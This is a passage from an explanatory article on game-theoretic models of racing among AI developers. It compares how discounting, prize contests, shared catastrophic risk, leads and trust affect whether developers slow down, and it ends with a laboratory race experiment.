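These models give the direction of rivalry's effect on developers. Gan tries to measure its size by asking how much safer a one-month delay would have to make the world before a developer would accept it.

His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, uses 5 percent for safety, and serves customers with the rest. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, every developer keeps a business of some value, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership.

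The condition uses five symbols.

- *N* is the number of developers, 3 in the baseline.
- *r* is the discount rate, the value a developer loses by receiving its money a month later. It is 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year.
- *κ* (kappa) is the strength of the contest. A one-month lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by *e*^*κ*, where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The baseline *κ* of 0.075 makes that about 8 percent better odds for a month's lead, and 2.5 times better for a year's.
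- *π* is the prize as a share of everything the industry will be worth at the end, including the prize. It is one half in the baseline and has nothing to do with circles.
- *V* is the value of a month, meaning how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard.

The cumulative hazard is the sum of each month's danger. A danger of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which corresponds to an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. A *V* of 1 percent means another month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01.

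Suppose one developer considers arriving a month later while its rivals keep to their dates. The hazard from its research would fall by *V*. But that research produces only one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so the developer's chance of surviving would improve by *V*/*N*. The other developers would get the same improvement, but the first developer ignores that benefit to them.

The delay costs the developer *r* because its money comes later. It also worsens its odds of winning. When all are level, each wins with probability 1/*N*, and a month's delay lowers that probability by *κ* × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). Multiplying by the prize, and dividing by what the developer expects to receive in total, turns this into a proportional loss of *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. The developer therefore accepts the month only if

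*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives Gan's condition:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Under a common rule, all the developers arrive a month later. The full reduction in hazard now counts, each developer's odds of winning stay the same, and one of them still gets the prize. The delay is worthwhile for them jointly whenever *V* ≥ *r*.

To put the baseline in dollars, suppose each developer's business will be worth $100 billion and the prize is another $300 billion. With a one-in-three chance of the prize, each developer expects $200 billion. A month's delay costs a developer $0.5 billion in lost time and another $5 billion because it lowers the chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. The total, $5.5 billion, is 2.75 percent of the $200 billion it expects. But the developer counts only a third of the hazard it removes, so the delay is worthwhile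 only if it reduces the hazard by three times that percentage, about 8.3 percent.

Of that 8.3 percent, discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality for 0.50 and the contest for 7.5. The common rule requires only the 0.25, so a racing developer demands 33 times as much added safety in return for a month's delay as the industry would.

### From the condition to the pace of development

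In the baseline, slowing down brings diminishing benefits because safety research has already removed much of the danger by the time each new capability arrives. Developers slow down until *V* falls to the required level, which is 8.3 percent when they are racing and 0.25 percent under a common rule.

| | Required *V* (% a month) | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
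| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest, but each counts a third of the hazard | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Arrival takes 18 months if developers race and 69 months under the common rule. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent, so most of the benefit comes from a delay of several years. With the full delay, the chance is 6 percent, and it falls to about 4 percent if every developer also puts a quarter of its compute into safety.

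Cutting research to almost nothing delays arrival by only 51 months because Gan assumes that each developer's compute doubles every six months, however little research it does. After 69 months, a developer has nearly 3,000 times as much compute as it started with, and even a tiny share of that supports a lot of research. For the same reason, halving research from 50 to 25 percent of compute delays arrival by only about four months.

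How much of the problem the contest explains depends on which force is removed first. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent under racing and 6 percent under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers the chance to 12 percent, so the contest appears to explain 91 percent of the gap. If developers first start counting all the hazard they add, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent. In that order, the contest appears to explain only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

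The order in which the prize and the shared risk are considered matters because their effects multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a reduction in it to make up for any private loss, including lower odds of winning, as one that counts all of it. The contest therefore does much more damage when developers ignore part of the hazard. Neither percentage alone is enough to decide whether to change the prize or the liability rules.

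Much of the result also depends on Gan's inputs. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest without measuring it. He assumed that racing developers put half their compute into capability research and chose the *κ* that makes them do so, which means the contest's 7.5 is whatever remains after accounting for the other two terms.

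This matters most for people who think the danger is smaller. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a racing developer requires 1.7 percent a month. The contest then explains 69 or 20 percent of the gap, depending on the order, or 44 percent on average. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, developers would put half their compute into research even without a contest, because discounting and the hazard externality are enough. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a rapid takeoff and would probably be higher if they did, but many researchers may hold views under which his main result doesn't apply.

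The case for delay also depends on how fast safety research progresses. The baseline assumes that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two thirds, and that research on weak models is as effective as research on strong ones. This conflicts with Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little. If he is right, a long wait at the start of the takeoff period is worth less than Gan's figures imply. If safety research made no progress, a slower takeoff would only prolong the danger, so *V* would be negative and even the best common rule would be to proceed at full speed.

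Safety effort is fixed in the model, so developers can't increase it in response to danger. When Gan raises it for everyone from 5 to 25 percent of compute, racing developers increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. The faster capability research offsets part of the safety gain, so Gan expects little from the audits in the White House accord.

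Developers in the model earn nothing from serving customers, so they lose no sales by doing research. Counting lost sales would make racing less attractive, unless better AI systems bring in more revenue than the research displaces. Each developer also chooses one research share for the whole period and can't react to its rivals' progress, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can.

Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft of his working paper, then checked the output himself. The condition for a month's delay is simple enough to verify by hand. The percentages depend on the code and the inputs, so they are best read as an illustration of how large the effect could be.

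### The number of developers

As the number of developers grows, each one demands more in return for a month's delay, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the hazard.

| Developers | Required *V* (% a month) | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% |

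Developers can spend at most 95 percent on capability research because 5 percent is reserved for safety, and adding a fifth developer changes nothing further.

This table assumes that the same total danger is divided among however many developers there are. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, each one faces the full danger that its recklessness poses to itself, and may do less research as the number of developers grows. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

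Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that more competitors usually mean more danger, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although their models work differently. In these models, a merger ends duplicated spending and also gives the merged company less reason to hurry. None of the models includes what customers lose when a few companies control the market. In Gan's model, publishing every research finding immediately would remove the contest without any merger.

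### One developer slowing down alone

David Sacks objects to companies' calls for a common slowdown. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, he says that companies that want to slow down can do so without anyone else's approval. Gan's model shows what slowing down alone would achieve. One developer reduces its research to the level in the first column, and the other two choose their best response.

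| The developer's research share | Its rivals' response | Chance of catastrophe | If all three used the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When every developer races, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent and each developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research. If only one developer slows as far as the common rule would require, the risk falls by 18 percentage points. That is a large reduction for a single company, but only 27 percent of what the rule achieves. More modest restraint achieves a similar fraction.

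Slowing down alone is also expensive. By Gan's formulas, the developer's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1 percent. In the dollar example above, allowing for the risk of catastrophe and the time until the money arrives, each developer's prospects are worth about $48 billion when all three race and about $158 billion under a common rule. A developer that slows down alone has prospects worth just under $40 billion, while each of its rivals has about $100 billion. If all three had agreed to the rule and one broke it by racing at the usual 50 percent, that developer would have about $224 billion, so the developers again face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

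A delay of a few weeks leaves racing developers almost no worse off overall, because they have already chosen the speed at which the gain and the loss from one more month balance. If Anthropic's six-week postponement in November 2026 had delayed its arrival by the same amount, its one-in-three chance of arriving first would have fallen by about 2.5 percentage points, and the lower risk would have made up for nearly all of that. Sacks is right that companies can slow down by themselves, but self-interest supports only short delays. Hindustan Times reports Amodei's argument that to slow down together, the companies also need a waiver from competition law, so that the authorities don't treat it as collusion.

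Models differ on whether one developer's slowdown leads its rivals to slow down too. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a credible commitment to slow down should lead competitors to do the same, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize and the number of developers. If the prize is three times the value of each developer's other business, a single rival slows down, two rivals don't react, and three speed up if they have any compute left to move into research. A larger prize makes rivals more likely to slow down, because a developer that is well placed to win has less to gain from going faster and more to lose in a catastrophe.

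## When mutual restraint can hold without enforcement

An agreement to slow down can hold without enforcement if the developers are in a Stag Hunt, where each wants to hold back as long as the other does. They only need to trust each other to do so. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so somebody has to enforce the agreement.

People who say "if we don't build it, they will" usually have the Prisoner's Dilemma in mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast for AI was reportedly influential in Washington, thought any arms-control deal would be unstable because either side could break out and win a decisive lead. More recently, Hunter Ash has argued that nuclear deterrence is no precedent, because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but if advanced AI is as dangerous as its critics fear, building it already amounts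 to using it. A country that holds back would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, responds to both men with a model in which a much smaller chance of catastrophe can be enough for restraint to hold.

### How likely a disaster has to be

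Two sides each decide once whether to build superintelligent AI. If neither builds it, both get 0. If one side builds it first and keeps control of it, that side receives *W* and the other receives *L*, which is usually negative. The first side to build it loses control with probability *d*, in which case both sides receive *D*, the large negative payoff from doom. If both sides build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

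Suppose the rival holds off. Building then brings (1 − *d*)*W* − *d*|*D*|, where |*D*| is the size of the loss from doom, and holding off brings 0. The two are equal when

*d*\* = *W*/(*W* + |*D*|).

Below *d*\* it pays to build, and above it it pays to hold off.

If the rival builds, holding off has an expected payoff of (1 − *d*)*L* − *d*|*D*|. Building replaces *L* with an even chance of *W* or *L* and leaves the doom term unchanged, so it is better than holding off at any *d* below 1. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when *d* is below *d*\* and a Stag Hunt when it is above.

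If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, *d*\* is 10 percent. The table shows one side's payoffs with *W* = 10, *L* = −10 and *D* = −90.

| | *d* = 5% | *d* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only its rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At 5 percent, a side does better by building, whether its rival holds off (5 against 0) or builds (−4.5 against −14). At 20 percent, a side does better by holding off if it expects its rival to hold off (0 against −10), but by building if it expects its rival to build (−18 against −26).

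Ash's threshold of 50 percent applies if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

There is no dilemma if the danger is small and the winner gains more than the loser loses. With *L* = −4 instead of −10, each side expects 3 if both build and avoid doom. Both then prefer a race to mutual restraint as long as *d* is below 3/93, or about 3 percent. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Someone who expects AI's benefits to reach the losers too may believe the world is in this game, and would see no reason for an agreement.

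The ratio of *D* to *W* depends on who is deciding. Nine to one looks modest for a government that counts all its citizens. But a reader pointed out in a comment on the post that a leader who would otherwise grow old and die may hope to live vastly longer by winning. If that makes *W* as large as |*D*|, the leader will hold off only when the chance of doom reaches 50 percent.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion, although neither of the two countries in its model can abstain. One of them is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived harm from hurrying exceeds the advantage of being first, though the countries may still hurry. By contrast, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial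 General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage.

### Trust, disagreement and the loser's system

The blog post concludes that, given their own estimates of the danger, the heads of the AI companies could agree to hold off. It reports that Amodei and Musk have put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more. But Altman has said only that it is "not zero", which could mean 5 percent or 20 percent.

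One side's scepticism about the risk is enough to restart the race. Suppose A believes *d* is 20 percent and B believes it is 5 percent, with the payoffs in the table. B will build regardless of what A does. A knows this and builds too, because building gives it −18 and holding back gives it −26. Both sides build, even though each, by its own estimate of *d*, would have preferred that neither did.

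Overconfidence also undermines mutual restraint. If each side thinks its own chance of losing control of the AI is 5 percent and its rival's is 20 percent, both will build it.

Even two sides that agree that *d* is 20 percent may race if they doubt each other. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B building. A's expected payoff is −26*q* if it holds off and −10(1 − *q*) − 18*q* if it builds, so A holds off only if *q* is below 56 percent. If *d* is 12 percent, just over the threshold, A holds off only if *q* is below 19 percent. Racing is therefore almost as hard to avoid in a Stag Hunt near the threshold as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

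The post notes that *L* doesn't appear in the formula for *d*\*, so the fear of losing can never turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. That is correct, but fear makes trust harder. If the loss is 40 instead of 10, A holds off at *d* = 20 percent only if *q* is below 33 percent, rather than below 56 percent.

Promises are of limited help because a side that secretly plans to build will make the same ones as an honest side. It still wants its rival to hold off, since it then gets −10 instead of −18. The support that rival executives gave Amodei in September 2026 is therefore weak evidence of their intentions. A step that sets a developer back, such as Anthropic's postponed training run, is stronger evidence.

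The post also assumes that only the winner's system can cause doom, because the first superintelligence would stop or control any later one. This assumption makes restraint look harder than it may be. If instead each system had its own 20 percent chance of causing doom, the chance would rise to 36 percent when both sides build. Each side's expected payoff would then be −32.4, which is worse than the −26 it would expect if it held off while the other built. Restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so neither side would have to trust the other.

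With these payoffs, that happens whenever *d* is above 11 percent, so the game is a Stag Hunt only when *d* is between 10 and 11 percent. If the loser's uncontrolled system has only a one-in-four chance of causing doom, the range widens to between 10 and 44 percent. After the Hugging Face attack, the post's assumption is hard to defend for disasters short of extinction.

### When developers can watch and respond

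Real developers also set their speed month by month and can react to each other, as the two firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a complete stop) and 1 (racing), while the safety threshold, the highest capability that is still safe, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. Both firms face a common hazard whenever the most capable system is above the threshold.

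Three other quantities matter.

- *α* (alpha) is how fast a firm's profit grows when it races, leaving its rival aside.
- *β* (beta) is how fast a racing rival shrinks that profit. It is smaller than *α*, so both firms' profits grow if they advance together.
- The effective hazard is a single constant rate of disaster. It makes a race that starts at the safety threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the true hazard, which may rise as the firms leave safety behind.

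Fudenberg and Koh's first theorem divides the possibilities into three regions. The last column uses *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | What can last | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not universal racing | Above 1.0 |

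When two level firms both slow from 1 to 0.5, each loses 1.0 in profit growth from its own slowdown and regains 0.5 from its rival's. Pacing together is therefore worthwhile if the hazard they avoid is greater than the net loss of 0.5. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses 1.0 and regains nothing. At an effective hazard of 0.9, the firms therefore prefer pacing together, but neither wants to slow down if it expects its rival to race.

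Fudenberg and Koh use a discount rate of 3 in this example, but the units of time are arbitrary. If that rate represents 10 percent a year, the hazard of 0.9 represents 3 percent a year and the cutoffs are about 1.7 and 3.3 percent. These numbers illustrate the theorem and are not estimates for AI.

They also follow a leader that is exactly at the safety threshold, with capability 0.20 against its rival's 0.10. If the leader paces while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's payoff, per unit of its initial rate of profit, depends on what happens next. (The last figure in the table follows from their formulas.)

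| The leader's choice | After the rival catches up | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races at once | It never does | 0.3448 |
| Paces | Both race | 0.3396 |
| Paces | Both pace | 0.3699 |

If the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up its lead for a short period of safety and loses about 1.5 percent. If the rival will stop at the threshold, the same slowdown gains the leader 7 percent. The danger and the technology are the same in both cases, so the leader's decision depends entirely on what it expects its rival to do.

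In both cases, a follower races until it catches up. The burst of Chinese releases in September 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether Chinese developers would pace themselves if they caught up.

### The threat of renewed racing

Two firms can also sustain restraint through a threat. Each paces itself as long as both always have, and after any breach both race forever. They need no court or inspector to enforce this, because once a rival is racing, a firm's best reply is to race too.

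In the example, two firms level at the safety threshold get 0.40 each by pacing forever and 0.345 each by racing, so neither wants to set off a race. At an effective hazard of 0.4, they would each get 0.417 by racing, so a return to racing would be no punishment. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for many kinds of profit function, permanent pacing can last exactly when each firm values it at least as much as joint racing, both now and at every later point. This result requires that the hazard never gets high enough to make the threat to race unbelievable.

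The arrangement works less well if a firm can hide its progress. Because the punishment lasts forever, a single false alarm could start a race that never ends.

Whether restraint holds also depends on where the firms start. A firm that stops with its system already above the threshold still faces the hazard from that system, and its profits stop growing while safety catches up. For a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that two level firms wait only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time, or a little under four years if the discount rate represents 10 percent a year. Otherwise they race, although they would have paced if they had started at the threshold. Restraint may therefore be harder to begin once an industry is well ahead of its safety knowledge than it would have been to maintain from the threshold.

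Faster safety research usually helps. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 then rules out universal racing. But if the hazard grows with the gap between capability and safety, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, so even safety progress close to the maximum speed of development doesn't eliminate the racing equilibrium.

### If the rival will deploy anyway

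In the models discussed so far, a greater danger makes restraint easier. Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He finds a "suicide region" in which players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so, and the region grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

Two players are ready to deploy an AI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, if the AI is safe, gets its full value *V*, while the other gets nothing. The AI is safe with probability *p*. If it isn't, both players lose *C*. The first player therefore expects *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *I*, and the second expects −(1 − *p*)*C*. The expected loss from disaster is the same either way, so going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*p*, however large *C* is.

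The first player profits compared with having no AGI only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *p*)*C*)/*p*. The suicide region lies between these two values. With invented numbers of *I* = 1, *p* = 0.8 and *C* = 20, it runs from 1.25 to 6.25. Doubling *C* to 40 raises the upper end to 11.25 but doesn't change the lower end.

At *V* = 4 and *C* = 20, the player that deploys first expects −1.8 and the other expects −4, so deploying first brings the smaller expected loss. Each player would get 0 if nobody deployed, but the comparison excludes that outcome because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys and the chance of disaster is the same.

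That assumption produces the disagreement. Suppose both players can hold off, in which case each gets 0, and that each has an even chance of going first if both try to deploy. A player then gets −1.8 if it deploys alone, −2.9 if both try and −4 if only its rival does. This is a Stag Hunt, as is every game in the suicide region, because deploying there is worse than no AGI but better than coming second. Tan acknowledges the difference when he discusses Abraham and colleagues, who study the choice to start racing. He studies a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is a given.

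The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also face a rival that always races. The leader still slows down if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, because slowing down provides a period of safety, which waiting does not do in Tan's model. Tan's result fits the last weeks before a determined rival deploys, when nothing can stop it. It is less convincing for companies that are years from AGI and can still influence each other. However, with a dozen frontier developers, a single one that nobody can influence is enough to put the others in the situation Tan models.

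Tan's players race even harder if each thinks its own AI is safer, though they can't both be right. Suppose a player puts the chance of safety at 80 percent for its own system and 70 percent for its rival's. With *C* = 20, its expected loss from coming second is now 6 instead of 4. Its expected loss from going first is 4 plus the deployment cost of 1, so it would deploy even if the AI were worth nothing to it. The size of the disaster now matters, and a larger one gives the player more reason to hurry. Those who fear AI most may therefore race hardest if they also trust themselves most.

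One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. In the example with equal safety, if the second player received 44 percent of the AI's value, neither player would rush to deploy until *V* reached 11.25, the point at which their combined gain covers their combined expected losses. But Tan's winner dominates everyone else, so a sharing contract signed beforehand would be hard to enforce.

### Whether racing serves the racer

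Advocates of racing usually defend it on grounds of self-interest, especially for the United States. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept self-interest as the aim but argue that racing doesn't serve it. They start with the payoffs they attribute to the advocates and revise them in three steps. Each row gives the payoffs for one side.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
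|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the added risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the winner's dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The added risks include nuclear instability, misuse and preventive war, all of which remain even when an AI does what its makers intend. Racing also leaves less time for safety work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. Warnings from safety tests also do little good if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop.

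The winner of the race may not dominate its rivals. A rival only slightly behind could steal the leading system or sabotage the data centres that run it, so the leader might need to be far ahead. An explosive acceleration in AI research could create such a lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

In the table, lowering the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 makes that outcome worse but doesn't change either side's best choice. In the third row, racing is still never worse than holding back. The game becomes a Stag Hunt only when the payoff for mutual restraint rises to 5. The table arguably understates the effect of the added risks, because they lower the payoff when both sides race but not when one side races alone. A lone racer can also lose control, and counting that danger could produce a Stag Hunt without any gains from cooperation.

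Even in the last row, a side that knows its rival will race does better by racing too, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race. They consider that certainty unrealistic and argue that a state that holds back makes its rivals substantially less likely to race. Their argument depends heavily on this last claim, which is its weakest premise.

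The payoff numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but we can still use them to illustrate how much our choice might need to influence the rival's for the argument to work. Suppose a rival has an 80 percent chance of racing if we race. Racing then brings us 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. If holding back leaves that chance at 80 percent, it brings only 0.2 × 5 = 1. Holding back becomes the better choice once it lowers the rival's chance of racing below 72 percent. A fairly small influence would be enough here, but with no influence we should race.

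Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support the premise partly by arguing that there was no race to AGI when they wrote, in July 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many frontier models were free to download. They also cite research that found no good evidence that China was racing to AGI. The claim that there was no race was easier to defend before President Trump told American companies not to slow down. Chinese developers may still be less committed to racing than Washington assumes, and if so, American restraint could affect them more than it affects rival American companies.

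The formal models disagree about whether one developer's slowdown leads others to slow down. A leader that paused for a few weeks to test this could not tell a follower that planned to slow down after catching up from one that planned to keep racing, because both would use the pause to catch up.

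## How being ahead or behind changes the willingness to take risks

A developer that is a year ahead can stop for a month and still lead by eleven months, while one that is only a month ahead would lose its whole lead. Most of the models so far assume that developers start level, so they leave this difference out.

Gan's formula for the odds of winning gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. In his baseline, each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. Suppose two developers compete, the winner takes the whole prize, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. The table shows what gaining one month on the rival is worth.

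| Position | Chance of winning | Gain from one more month | Extra risk of disaster worth taking for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years ahead | 94% | 0.4 points | 0.5% |
| 1 year ahead | 71% | 1.5 points | 2.1% |
| Level | 50% | 1.9 points | 3.6% |
| 1 year behind | 29% | 1.6 points | 5.1% |
| 3 years behind | 6% | 0.5 points | 6.8% |

Gaining or losing a month matters most when the two developers are level. When they are far apart, a month changes little for either, so the leader can slow down, and the laggard may give up if hurrying costs more than half a point of the prize. But a laggard that stays in the race will accept more danger than the leader, because it has less to lose in a disaster. Amodei's estimates of the leads place all the American and Chinese developers in the middle three rows of the table.

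The figures in the last column depend heavily on the assumption that the loser gets nothing. If second place were worth half as much as first, a developer a year behind would accept an extra risk of only 1.2 percent, and one a year ahead would accept 0.9 percent.

### When a laggard cuts corners

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states competing to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state learns more about the technology over time, at a pace that depends partly on luck. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If there is a disaster, both states get −1.

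A simplified version shows when a laggard gambles. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits, which gives it −*e*. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses anyway. Deploying is better when

*e*(*w* + *d*) > *d*.

With a 20 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of disaster, the laggard gambles if *e* is above one third. If *e* is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is still 10 percent, it gives up when its chance of winning is below 2.5 percent. A laggard is therefore dangerous when it strongly dislikes losing (a high *e*) and is close enough to have a real chance of winning.

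Suppose the laggard catches up. It now understands the technology better, so deploying the same version carries a 1 percent chance of disaster and a 29 percent chance of winning. It also has an even chance of winning if both states wait, so waiting gives it −*e*/2 and the condition becomes *e*(*w* + *d*) > 2*d*. Both states then deploy if *e* is above about 0.07. At *e* = 0.8, catching up makes the former laggard safer, because it takes a 1 percent risk instead of a 10 percent risk. At *e* = 0.2, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because a laggard would wait but two evenly matched states both deploy.

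In the full model, states can try repeatedly and the leader can respond. The same pattern holds for a range of settings. The leader may also hurry to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

In this model, safer technology can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one case with *e* = 0.3, the states can settle on leaving the most powerful version unused if each use carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, but they always use it if the risk is below about 17 percent. Safety research that cut the risk per use from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make disaster more likely overall. In Gan's model, by contrast, extra safety work still lowers the risk.

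The laggard's gamble makes sense only if an immature system can win outright. That is plausible for a cyberweapon used in a crisis, but less so for a company that skips its safety tests, since customers can still buy the leader's better model. Rivals may not know how far apart they are, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that this uncertainty also changes how much risk they take.

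### Technology in exchange for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, explains why the leader may not be able to pay a laggard that is dangerous because it is desperate to stop racing. The laggard can spend a lump sum on the race. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead to fear the laggard, and the laggard will expect this from the start.

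They propose that the leader share knowledge in return for the laggard stopping its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. The gap stays constant, so the laggard can always resume racing if the leader stops sharing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while they forgo nuclear weapons.

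In the model, every discovery brings some immediate benefit, and one of them will turn out to be transformative AI. The state that makes that discovery gains permanently, and the other loses permanently. Research also causes accidents that hurt both. In one example, research succeeds in 40 percent of periods, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the decisive one. If the leader is one discovery ahead, the laggard would rather race than accept a deal to share discoveries, because it could easily win. If the lead is three or more, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries because it will probably win anyway. Both accept the deal only when the lead is two.

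This middle range appears when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable and the stakes of the final one are high. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far behind drops out on its own. If they are worth too much, no lead is the right size for a deal. Higher stakes can make a deal easier, because the leader then has more to fear from a race and will share even with a somewhat weaker rival.

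The model measures leads in discoveries rather than months, so nobody can say whether the six to twelve months between American and Chinese developers falls in the right range. The deal ends duplicated work and the laggard's accidents, but the leader keeps researching throughout and doesn't have to slow down. The laggard must also accept that the leader will reach transformative AI first, which Beijing may find intolerable if it expects to lose as much as the model assumes. American policy has moved in the opposite direction by restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

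### A laboratory race

These models assume that players calculate. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them to play companies in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose safe work, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe work, which moved them forward 1.5. They earned 1 point each if both chose safe work and 2 each if both chose unsafe work. If only one chose unsafe work, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

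Unsafe work also created a risk of a setback, which wiped out a winning or tied player's earnings from the race. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe. A player who lost the race faced no setback.

The payoffs below follow from these rules for a race of nine rounds, the expected length, if each player makes the same choice throughout.

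| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

In the 10 percent treatment, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones, so there is no dilemma. In the other treatments, the choice resembles a Stag Hunt, but players could also mix safe and unsafe rounds. A player who chooses unsafe only once against a rival who is always safe wins the race, and even in the 90 percent treatment runs only a 10 percent risk of a setback. That player would expect 99 points.

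People chose unsafe work 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference between the 60 and 90 percent treatments but found none (the difference was 0.03 standard deviations). They added the 10 percent treatment later, and it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. They had also expected people who chose riskier gambles beforehand to choose unsafe work more often, but the gamble choices did not predict this.

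The rival's previous move predicted much more. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one, enough to raise a 50 percent probability to 70 percent. This analysis was exploratory, and the estimate depends on the method. In the preplanned regression, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others, a rival's unsafe move raises the odds by only about a third after the player's own safe move, and chance could explain the result. That regression may understate the effect, because players who copy each other's unsafe moves also make their pair more reckless.

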